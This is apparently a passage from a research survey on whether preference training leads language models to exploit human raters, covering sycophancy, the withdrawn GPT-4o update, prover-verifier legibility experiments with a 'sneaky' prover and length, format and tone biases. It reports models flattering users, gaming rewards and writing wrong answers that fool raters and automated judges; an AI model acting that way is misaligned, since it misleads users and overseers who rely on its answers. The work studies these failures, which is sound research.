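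These choices are direct evidence that people can reward a wrong answer over a right one, which a model would need to learn to exploit them. They are weaker evidence about whether training teaches models to do so. Sharma and colleagues followed a model through reinforcement learning and found that some kinds of sycophancy increased, but the model was already sycophantic at the start.

Shapira and colleagues use their idealized version of the training to work out how much this opportunity changes a model's behaviour. Let q be the share of the before model's answers to a prompt that agree with the user's false belief. Training changes that share by

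q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight, exp(β r), of the agreeing answers, m₀ is the average weight of the others, and Z is the average weight of all answers.

Because of the factor q(1 − q), training changes the rate of agreement less when the before model almost always or almost never agreed with the false belief. Suppose training gives agreeing answers twice the weight of the others. If the before model agreed half the time, the rate rises from 50% to 67%. If it agreed only 2% of the time, the rate rises to just under 4%. A comparison using questions the before model nearly always gets right could therefore miss a strong bias in the reward.

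The effect also depends on the strength of training. Weak optimization makes agreement more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward. Strong optimization gives much more weight to the highest rewards, so a few sycophantic answers with exceptional rewards can reverse the direction of the change. A lightly trained model may look safe even though further training with the same reward would make it sycophantic.

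Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n sampling, where selection increases a fault only if replies with that fault are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. This helps to explain the persuasion experiment. Choosing the best of 12 replies is strong selection, yet it lowered accuracy by only about two points, so the replies that the reward model scored highest were probably not much less accurate than the rest. Selection also has less effect when the replies vary less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as a reason why their reward model had a smaller effect on commercial models, whose replies may be more alike.

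Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that rewards often favour agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. But their theory concerns how often a model gives sycophantic answers, and takes people's reactions to agreement as given. Those reactions also affect whether people approve of more wrong answers.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In small trials, users seemed to like the updated model, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company thought its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which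 had been limiting sycophancy.

As in the simulated shop, the favourable ratings came before the problem became clear. But the users in the trials were not necessarily the people who later complained, so the episode doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The account also includes no figures for how many answers were correct before and after the update.

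## Real capability gains and harder remaining errors

Preference training can improve a model, and researchers can mistake the improvement for exploitation of raters. The answers may get better in ways that the gold label doesn't score, so quality rises more than the scores show. The model may also stop making the mistakes that raters catch most easily. Raters then approve a larger share of the remaining wrong answers, even if training didn't teach the model to persuade them.

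### Improvements that the gold label misses

A gold label usually covers one point, such as the final number in a calculation, while raters read the whole answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of how to train models to reason, notes that models rewarded only for final answers regularly reach correct answers through wrong reasoning. A careful rater may reject such an answer, and the rejection then counts as a mistake because the final answer matches the gold label.

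Suppose raters approve 90% of correct final answers with a sound explanation and 40% of those with a faulty one. If training cuts the share of faulty explanations among correct answers from 40% to 20%, the true positive rate rises from 70% to 80%. The same rise contributed 5.3 points of approval in the first worked example of splitting an approval gain. Here, those points would come from better explanations.

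Relevance and completeness can raise approval in the same way. Two answers about a medicine may both give the correct dose, while only one warns against taking it with alcohol. A rater has good reason to prefer the answer with the warning, but both would get the same label for dose accuracy.

The direct test is to have experts score the missing qualities without knowing which model wrote each answer. They mark whether the explanation is sound and which points it covers, using a list agreed before they see any answers, because a long answer can look complete when it isn't. Researchers then compare approval of the two models' answers among those with the same marks. If the gap in approval disappears, better explanations and fuller coverage probably account for it.

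Another test is to tell raters the correct answer, point out any mistakes, and ask for their verdicts again. Raters should still prefer a fuller explanation, but should withdraw approval that depended on missing an error. People lowered their ratings of Liang and colleagues' chatbot trained on immediate feedback in this way once they learned the outcome.

Improvements that aren't scored, such as better explanations, should mostly raise approval of correct answers, since a wrong answer can't have a fully sound explanation. With Wen and colleagues' general reward, almost all of the extra approvals went to wrong answers, so better explanations of correct answers can't account for much of the increase.

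### When training removes the obvious mistakes

Gold labels also don't distinguish a wrong answer with one slip from one that is nonsense throughout. In *Guiding Through Complexity* (2024), a study of training data for hard mathematics problems, reviewers counted the faulty steps in four models' wrong solutions to 60 problems. On average, 62.6% of the steps were wrong in one Command-R model's solutions, compared with 11.7% in GPT-4o-mini's. A rater who checks a few steps at random will probably catch the Command-R model's mistakes but may well miss GPT-4o-mini's.

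A change in the mix of errors can by itself raise the false positive rate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 wrong. Thirty of the wrong answers contain an obvious error, and raters approve 20% of them. The other 20 contain a subtle error, and raters approve 70% of them. In total, raters approve 6 + 14 = 20 of the 50 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 40%.

Training then fixes 20 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else. Raters now approve 2 + 14 = 16 of the 30 remaining wrong answers, a false positive rate of 53%. The rate has risen by 13 points although no answer has become more convincing, and raters approve fewer wrong answers in total than before. The formula for splitting an approval gain would still attribute 5.3 points of approval to the higher false positive rate.

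Researchers can remove this artifact by looking only at questions that both models got wrong, as the third row of the table shows.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Wrong answers approved | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before model, all wrong answers | 30 | 20 | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| After model, all wrong answers | 10 | 20 | 16 of 30 | 53% |
| Before model, questions both models got wrong | 10 | 20 | 16 of 30 | 53% |
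| After model, same questions, if all its errors are now subtle | 0 | 30 | 21 of 30 | 70% |

On those 30 questions the before model's rate was already 53%, so the comparison correctly shows no change. The restriction works because the two models made the same errors on the same questions. In the last row, the after model still gets those 30 questions wrong, but the ten errors that were obvious are now subtle. The false positive rate rises from 53% to 70%, even though raters are no more likely to approve a subtle error than they were before training.

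That 17-point rise is close to the smallest of the three that Wen and colleagues found on questions both models got wrong. However, the design of their reading task nearly rules out this explanation. Each question had only two options, so when both models were wrong, they had picked the same wrong option and differed only in how they argued for it.

It could apply more easily to their programming task, because a program can fail in many ways. But in the published pair of wrong programs, the preference-trained model's program was harder to recognize as wrong, even though it failed more of the full test suite.

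### Harder to check, with no reward for approval

If capability gains alone can make a model's answers harder to judge, this should happen even in a model trained without raters. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems, such as finding the total weight of a container of animals from how much each weighed compared with a pink frog. During PPO, a program checked only whether the final number was right, and no person or reward model judged the solutions. The model had previously received only light fine-tuning on mathematical text, so it had had little opportunity to learn what raters like.

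The model became much more accurate. Its solutions also grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct.

To measure how training affected legibility, meaning how easily a person can check an answer, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge solutions from the starting model, from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, and from a second kind of training. The contractors had 45 seconds to mark each solution "true" or "false", without a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers sampled up to one correct and one incorrect solution per problem from each model. They assigned these at random but gave each contractor a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from every checkpoint. After dropping four contractors who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgments.

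The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably but became slower and less accurate when judging those of the trained model. Kirchner and colleagues graph the accuracy at each checkpoint but don't give the values. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

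Contractors saw about as many correct solutions as incorrect ones at every checkpoint, so their accuracy didn't depend on how often the model was right. But the problems could still differ between checkpoints. The researchers excluded any problem on which a model was always right or always wrong in 128 attempts. A better model is always right on more of the easy problems, so its wrong solutions probably came from harder ones on average. Contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, which fits this explanation but could also happen if the model wrote less clearly on those problems.

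Another difficulty is that the contractors had to judge the whole solution, but the gold label depended only on the final number. A contractor who followed the instructions and rejected a garbled argument that reached the right number was counted as wrong. Some of the extra errors may therefore be sound judgments.

Nor does a fall in accuracy reveal whether people approved more wrong answers. When half of the solutions are correct, raters' accuracy is

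( S + 1 − F ) / 2

where S is the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. Take an invented fall from 85% to 70%. It could mean that F rose from 15% to 45% while S stayed at 85%. It could equally mean that S fell from 85% to 55% while F stayed at 15%, because contractors rejected whatever they couldn't follow. Unintelligible solutions seem more likely to cause rejections, but the published accuracy can't settle this.

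The experiment shows that raters can make many more errors when judging a model that nobody rewarded for approval, though it doesn't show that training for correctness makes people approve more mistakes. A higher error rate after preference training therefore isn't enough to establish exploitation, which is why Wen and colleagues needed their correctness-trained control.

### Restoring legibility

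Kirchner and colleagues also tried to keep solutions easy to check while the model improved. They called the model that writes solutions the prover and added a much smaller model, the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training ran in rounds:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. They instructed the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
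3. They added the new solutions, including the successful fakes, to the verifier's training data and began the next round.

The aim was a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects wrong ones, even those written to fool it. In the terms used for raters, it should have a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate, even on adversarial solutions.

Human contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. However, according to OpenAI, this training improved accuracy in solving the problems only half as much as rewarding correctness alone did. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

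The tax may be smaller than this suggests. The researchers acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose that point. They also used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes separating the two. Kim and Lee first train a solver for correctness, then train a "translator" model to turn its solutions into a form a weaker system can check.

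These results weaken one possible defence of preference-trained models, which is that errors always become harder to catch as a model improves. The helpful prover was considerably more accurate than the starting model, and people could judge its solutions just as well. As in preference training, it was rewarded partly for being convincing, in this case to a verifier. But in the helpful role it got no reward for a convincing wrong solution, and the verifier kept learning from wrong solutions that had fooled it. When the researchers rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone, its accuracy could fall below 20%.

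### Wrong answers where there used to be none

Instruction training can also change the mix of errors by making a model attempt questions it would previously have left unanswered. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Some were only pretrained, while others had been trained further on instructions, often with human feedback. The researchers scored about 4.2 million responses to questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, counting both refusals and text that wasn't an answer as avoidant.

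The further-trained models gave more right answers and more wrong ones because they avoided far fewer questions. They tended to give plausible wrong answers, while raw models tended to produce text that no one could read as an answer.

If researchers count every answer that isn't correct as wrong, a shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly can look like exploitation. Suppose a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and avoids 30. Raters approve half of the wrong answers and none of the avoidant ones, so the false positive rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. After training, the model answers all 50 of the questions it had missed or avoided, still wrongly, and raters still approve half of the wrong answers. The false positive rate is now 50%, and approval has risen by 15 points with no change in correctness.

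The model's shift away from avoiding questions counts as exploitation if raters favoured any confident attempt over an honest "I don't know" and the model therefore learned to attempt everything. Zhou and colleagues note that developers' training has usually penalized hedging. But the same shift appeared in the BLOOM family, whose trained versions had learned from a mixture of tasks without human feedback, so fine-tuning on example answers can evidently produce it too. Researchers should therefore report avoidant answers separately and use an SFT model as the before model.

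Zhou and colleagues also recruited people through Prolific, mostly non-experts, to mark each of the models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or say that they were unsure. The researchers looked for a range of difficulty in which people rarely accepted a wrong answer, and found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Anyone can see that "quoting" uses the letters of "ngiotuq", but few people can say from memory which is the largest city within 98 km of Altea. The news site Futurism put the share of misjudged answers at 10% to 40%.

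Zhou and colleagues plotted people's mistakes in this human study against question difficulty, not kind of model. The study is therefore not a before-and-after comparison, and it doesn't show whether people accepted wrong answers more readily from the trained models. Participants did not become more suspicious as questions got harder, even though the models were wrong more often on hard questions. If training leaves a model with errors mainly on hard questions, raters are unlikely to compensate by being more suspicious of those answers.

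Training may not have that effect, however. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that almost all of the later models it tested still made mistakes on almost every set of simple tasks, even after the researchers had removed faulty questions. An improvement mostly on harder questions could hide exploitation. If training in the earlier example had fixed the 20 subtle errors and left the 30 obvious ones, the false positive rate would have fallen from 40% to 20%. Raters could then have become much more willing to approve obvious errors without pushing the overall rate back above 40%.

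There is little evidence on how well people check the newest models. Zhou and colleagues collected further examples from models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but describe them as anecdotal. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that obvious fabrications are easy to catch but that users miss plausible ones. It gives no rate for either.

### Controls for harder errors

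A control model trained for correctness can show how hard errors become to catch when a model improves. Researchers compare it with the approval-trained model at a checkpoint where both are right equally often. If raters approve 53% of the control's wrong answers and 70% of the approval-trained model's, improvement alone can't explain the difference. When approval training hasn't raised correctness, the control will become more accurate than the approval-trained model almost immediately, so the best substitute for matching correctness is to match the amount of training and look only at questions that both models got wrong.

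The control model's answers need to stay readable. Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-trained model would be a poor control late in training, because raters might reject its wrong answers for being unintelligible, which would make the approval-trained model look worse by comparison. The control in Wen and colleagues' reading task had a similar weakness, since its training did not reward arguing well.

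Researchers can also match wrong answers by the type or severity of their errors. Let w be the share of a model's wrong answers that contain a given type of error, and f the share of those that raters approve. The overall false positive rate is the sum of w × f over all types, and the change in it splits in the same way as a change in approval:

ΔF = Σ Δw · f̄ + Σ w̄ · Δf

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of errors, and the second is the effect of raters approving the same type of error more often. In the example where training only fixed obvious errors, the first sum is 13 points and the second is zero.

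The comparison then depends on how researchers define severity. They can count the faulty steps, as in *Guiding Through Complexity*, or measure the share of a full test suite that a program fails. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score small portions of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions. Over successive rounds, the average score rose while the lowest stayed very low, so the flaws took up a smaller part of each solution. For strong models, experts should first recheck the gold labels. On most of the original benchmarks that *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* examined, most apparent errors came from wrong labels or badly written questions.

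Researchers mustn't define a subtle error as one that people miss. If training taught the model to disguise its mistakes, that definition would count the disguised ones as subtle, and matching would remove the effect they are looking for. Asking another language model to judge how serious the errors are carries a related risk. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that when a model learns to write wrong answers that convince one automated judge, those answers can also fool judges from other model families.

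The correctness-trained control is needed even with a good measure of severity, because a model may learn to make the types of mistake that raters miss. Suppose the control and the approval-trained model get the same 30 questions wrong. The control makes 10 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and the approval-trained model makes 30 subtle ones. If raters approve 20% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle errors from either model, approval rates don't differ between the models once errors are matched by severity. Across all 30 errors, though, the approval-trained model's approval rate is 17 points higher than the control's, and the reward for approval is the most likely cause. If raters also approved subtle errors more often from the approval-trained model, matching would show that its presentation was making the same kind of mistake more persuasive.

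Matching errors by type requires many wrong answers. With 100 from each model, split evenly between two types of error, the difference between the models' approval rates within one type has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Researchers could get more precise results by planting the same errors in correct answers from both models. This would measure how well each model's writing style conceals a mistake, though planted errors may not resemble those that either model makes by itself.

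## Length, format and confident tone

Preference training changes the style of a model's answers as well as the mistakes in them. Answers usually become longer, more heavily formatted and more confident, and raters may approve of these changes even when the answer is wrong. Ratings alone often can't show whether an approval gain from style reflects exploitation of raters or an incidental difference between the two models.

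### Controlling for length in summaries

OpenAI ran into the problem two years before InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They followed much the same steps as for InstructGPT, starting with SFT models that imitated the posters' own summaries. To evaluate a model, they had labelers choose between its summary of a post and the poster's, which they called the reference summary.

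Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. On the logistic scale, this gap corresponds to a rate at which the smaller model would win about two-thirds of direct comparisons with the larger one.

The researchers had tried to limit the influence of length in advance by keeping only posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens and aiming for summaries of fewer than 48. Within that range, labelers still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the RLHF models learned to write them.

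To estimate how much this mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It had two inputs, the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. If w is the probability that labelers prefer summary 1, the model can be written as

ln( w / (1 − w) ) = a₁ − a₂ + b · ln( length₁ / length₂ )

where a₁ and a₂ are scores for the two sources and b is the effect of length. For summaries of equal length the last term is zero, and the two scores alone give the length-controlled win rate.

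Adjusting for length lowered the RLHF models' win rate against the reference summaries by about five points. The larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time. Its lead over the supervised model of the same size is more relevant here, because the supervised model is equivalent to a "before" model. Length explained about a third of that lead, and the RLHF model did better at every length.

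The regression controlled only for length, so the remaining two-thirds still includes any effect of tone. The other third is not just style, because some of the extra length was useful. The RLHF models improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes, and a longer summary has room for more. The researchers also told labelers to give more weight to conveying the essence of a post than to being concise, so they had partly asked for a preference for longer summaries.

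Labelers could check a summary against the post, and they rated the RLHF models' summaries as more accurate too. That makes exploitation less likely than in tasks where raters can't check much, but the study had no gold labels.

### How a slight preference for length grows

The reward model in Stiennon and colleagues' study favoured length more strongly than people did. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other labelers compared the two versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so about 65% of the time. When the edit made a summary longer, both preferred the improved version about 89% of the time.

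In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how far such a bias can drive training. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: human judgments for general questions, Stack Exchange upvotes for technical questions, and automatically generated judgments for conversations.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
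| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

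On general questions, people had chosen the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores closely followed length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the reward model's training, during which its confidence stayed low on most pairs of answers and rose mainly on pairs where people had chosen the longer one. Training with PPO then more than doubled the length of the answers.

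To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band. On general questions, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands. More of the gain remained within bands on technical questions, perhaps because the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit.

They then replaced the learned reward with one that ignored content altogether,

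reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

which is highest when an answer reaches a target length L. Models trained on this formula did about as well against the SFT model as those trained on the learned reward. With 500 test prompts, differences of one or two points are well within chance.

Length alone does not explain the win rate of the model trained only for length. When the researchers drew eight answers to each general question from the SFT model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The length-trained model's answers were shorter, averaging 118 tokens, but won 56% of the time. Training for length must have changed something else, perhaps making the answers more descriptive. If so, adjusting for word count would miss part of the effect of rewarding length.

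These win rates come from language models that simulated human annotators. Feuer and colleagues (*Style Outweighs Substance*, 2025) found that such judges give style more weight than factual accuracy and safety, so real people might be less impressed by answers from a model trained with a length-only reward. The evidence about the training reward is firmer because it doesn't depend on the simulated annotators.

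### Formatting and friendliness in public votes

The voting site Chatbot Arena has far more data on how people react to style. Its ranking scores models with the logistic formula used for reward models. In 2024 its organizers added terms for style, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. For each pair of answers they calculated

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

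and similar quantities for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token difference matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but very little between answers of 500 and 520.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after this kind of scaling, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 56% of the time. An answer one standard deviation higher in lists would win less than 51% of the time. When the organizers left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

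Adjusting for style lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The rankings don't compare any of these models with its own earlier version, so the changes don't measure the effect of preference training. They do show that style can reverse the order of two models in a blind vote.

Arena later began adjusting its ranking for emojis and emotional tone too. According to its *Sentiment Control*, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a separate public ranking that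 adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting, since people may also react to how quickly an answer arrives.

*From Lists to Emojis* reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour responses with features such as lists, links, bold text and emojis. In its experiments, preference data introduced a significant formatting bias even when less than 1% of the data was biased.

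### Confident wording and missed errors

Votes for longer or friendlier answers don't show that anyone missed a mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested more directly whether people miss mistakes, by varying tone. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then checked the answers for several kinds of error. The researchers also annotated a sample themselves as a stand-in for experts.

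| Tone of answers | Factual errors marked by crowd workers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The more assertive answers contained more errors, but crowd workers marked fewer errors in them. Even if every mark was justified, the workers caught at most about 57% of the errors in cautious answers and 9% of those in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so these percentages are rough, but the difference is large.

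Hosking and colleagues also asked a separate group for overall quality ratings. Refusing to answer lowered a rating the most, while factual errors had much less effect. Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68, so a reward model fitted to such ratings could easily learn to favour it. There is less evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality, but the models also differed in many other ways. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

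Longer explanations can have an effect similar to confident wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. A confident tone is misleading when it doesn't vary with how likely the answer is to be correct. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

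Raters may also penalize poor presentation more than factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Having judges score factual accuracy separately from other qualities improved the language models' evaluations but made no significant difference to the crowd workers'.

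These effects can also appear in models that were not trained for approval. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models, including Meta's LLaMA, on people's conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the best imitation model with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the imitation models were no more accurate than the pretrained models they started from, and sometimes less accurate.

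One prompt asked how one machine learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an introductory paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong.

A researcher who compared the pretrained LLaMA with an assistant built from it could therefore see approval rise and correctness stay flat before any preference training. This is another reason to use an SFT model as the "before" model. However, the result doesn't entirely rule out preference training as a cause, because the imitation model may have copied a style that ChatGPT learned from raters.

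### Confounder or route

Suppose 20% of a model's wrong answers are long before preference training, and 80% are long afterwards. Raters approve 60% of long wrong answers and 30% of short ones, whichever model wrote them. The false positive rate then rises from 36% to 54%. If researchers compare only answers of similar length, the two models have the same false positive rate. Whether the 18-point rise is exploitation depends on why the answers became longer.

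In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In one version, the developers happened to raise the limit on answer length in the same update as the preference training. One arrow runs from the new limit to length, and another from length to approval. A separate arrow runs from preference training to approval, the effect the researchers want to measure. The new limit is a confounder because it changed at the same time as the training and also affects approval. Adjusting for length blocks the new limit's influence and correctly leaves nothing for preference training to explain.

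In the other version, the arrows form a single chain. Raters favour long answers, so the reward model gives them high scores. Training then makes answers longer, which leads raters to approve more of the wrong ones. Length is now what statisticians call a mediator, because training raises approval through it. Adjusting for length again removes all 18 points, even though they all come from exploitation.

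The ratings are the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at how the models were built. They can check whether the length limits, prompts and example answers were the same, and whether the reward model gives higher scores to longer wrong answers. Reward was strongly linked to length in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, which is evidence for the second diagram in those settings.

A control model trained for correctness also helps, because answers can grow longer without any reward for approval, as Kirchner and colleagues' mathematics solutions did. If 50% of the control's wrong answers were long, its false positive rate in the example would be 45%, so half of the 18-point rise would have happened without that reward.

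Length may also make an answer better. A longer answer can contain the working that led to the right result, or a warning the user needed. Lambert goes further in the Manning edition of the textbook on RLHF, arguing that style has value for readers and is intertwined with the information. So even when training lengthened answers because raters liked longer ones, some of the extra approval may be deserved. Gold labels help here because they show which answers are correct, and a wrong answer that wins approval by being longer fits the definition of exploitation much better than a correct one.

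Chatbot Arena's organizers still have a good reason to adjust for style, because they want to know which model gives better content, and style obscures that, whatever produced it. They acknowledge that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. In a study of exploitation, the analyses with and without the adjustment answer different questions.

| Analysis | Question it answers |
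|---|---|
| No adjustment | How much did approval of wrong answers change overall? |
| Adjustment for length | How much would it have changed if length had stayed the same? |
| Difference between the two | How much of the change came through length? |
| Comparison with a correctness-trained control | How much of the change came from rewarding approval? |

Researchers should therefore report results both with and without the adjustment for length. If a rise remains after the adjustment, it can't be due to length alone, but a rise that disappears may still be exploitation.

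### Four ways to remove differences in style

The simplest remedy is to compare only answers of similar length, but there may be very few such answers. On general questions, Singhal and colleagues' SFT model averaged 100 tokens and their PPO model 230. If both models' lengths were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 tokens, only about 1.5% of either model's answers would fall past the 165-token midpoint. Stiennon and colleagues had the same difficulty with news articles, where their RLHF models wrote summaries about half as long as those of models trained on news.

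The answers that match in length may also be unusual, since they would be the longest from the model before preference training and the shortest from the model after it. A model that normally writes 100 tokens may have reached 165 by repeating itself, while one that normally writes 230 may have stopped at 165 because the question was easy.

Regression uses all the answers, but it has to assume how length affects approval, and that assumption can greatly change the result, as it does with Stiennon and colleagues' news data. When labelers rated an article's first three sentences as a summary, the average score was 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summaries, which were 161 characters shorter. Among the three-sentence summaries, scores were 0.34 points higher for each extra 100 characters. At that rate, length would account for about 80% of the gap. The rate among the reference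 summaries was only 0.14 points, which would account for about a third.

A straight-line adjustment can also fail because more length doesn't always help. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings increased with length only until repetition became a problem. Results also depend on which features researchers adjust for. In the Arena ranking, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th after adjusting for length alone, to 8th for formatting alone, and to 10th for both. LMSYS warns that something unmeasured, such as step-by-step reasoning, may make an answer both longer and better, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality along with the style.

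Length limits avoid these calculations by making the answers similar in length from the start. But answers can still differ in length under a limit, as Stiennon and colleagues found with their limit of 48 tokens. A tight limit also changes the task, because it may cut off a necessary step or encourage a model to cram more into each line. Chandna and colleagues suspected that such cramming had happened in Wen and colleagues' programs. The answers being compared are then no longer the ones users would see.

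Attempts to limit answer length during training can fail. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, training failed to raise the reward in two of their three settings. Excluding long answers from training also failed in two settings. They had more success on technical questions when they balanced the preference data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. The resulting model wrote shorter answers than the SFT model, and the simulated annotators preferred its answers to those from standard PPO 57% of the time.

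Balanced data could also help show how preference training affects the number of wrong answers people approve. If researchers train one model on ordinary preferences and another on balanced ones, any difference in that number comes from a bias present in only one of the training sets. This is more direct than adjusting for length afterwards. But it wouldn't work everywhere, because on conversations the reward model still strongly favoured length after the researchers had balanced the data.

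The fourth remedy is to rewrite both models' answers in a common style before raters see them. An editor, who may be a person or a language model, gives the answers the same length, layout and tone while trying to preserve every claim. Unlike regression, this can adjust for stylistic features that nobody thought to measure. Researchers can learn more if the editor writes each model's answers in both models' styles and the versions are assigned to raters at random. The table shows invented approval rates for wrong answers.

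| | Before model's style | After model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Before model's content | 36% | 50% |
| After model's content | 40% | 54% |

Here the preference-trained model's style adds 14 points and its content adds 4. The editor should rewrite the answers in all four cells, including those that keep their original style, so that editing itself doesn't distort the comparison.

The weakness of rewriting is that the editor may change what an answer claims. Hosking and colleagues meant their instructions about tone to affect only style, but by their own count, assertive answers had about twice as many factual errors as cautious ones. Asking for caution also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Editing a finished answer carries a similar risk, though it should do less damage than an instruction given before the model writes.

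A capable editor may also correct mistakes without being asked. Suppose each model gives 100 wrong answers, and raters approve 40% of wrong answers and 80% of correct ones from either model. The editor fixes 20 of the before model's errors, because they are obvious, but only 5 of the after model's. If the researchers keep the original gold labels, the false positive rates appear to be 48% before training and 42% after. The before model then seems more misleading, and a real rise of up to six points after training would go unnoticed.

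An editor can also add errors, especially when the original answer hedges. Liang and colleagues' chatbot told a customer that a vacuum cleaner "may meet your requirement" when its filter type was unspecified. Rewriting this in a confident tone would produce a claim that the chatbot had no basis for making. Conversely, rewriting a confident falsehood as "this may be true" makes it harder to call wrong. Hedging is part of what an answer claims, so no editor can standardize it completely without changing the content.

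Researchers can limit the damage by having experts check the rewritten answers and assign new gold labels. Discarding every answer that the editor changed would create another bias, because it would remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones. When rewriting preserves the claims, it removes many of the clues that raters could use to identify the model.

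## When raters can tell which model wrote the answer

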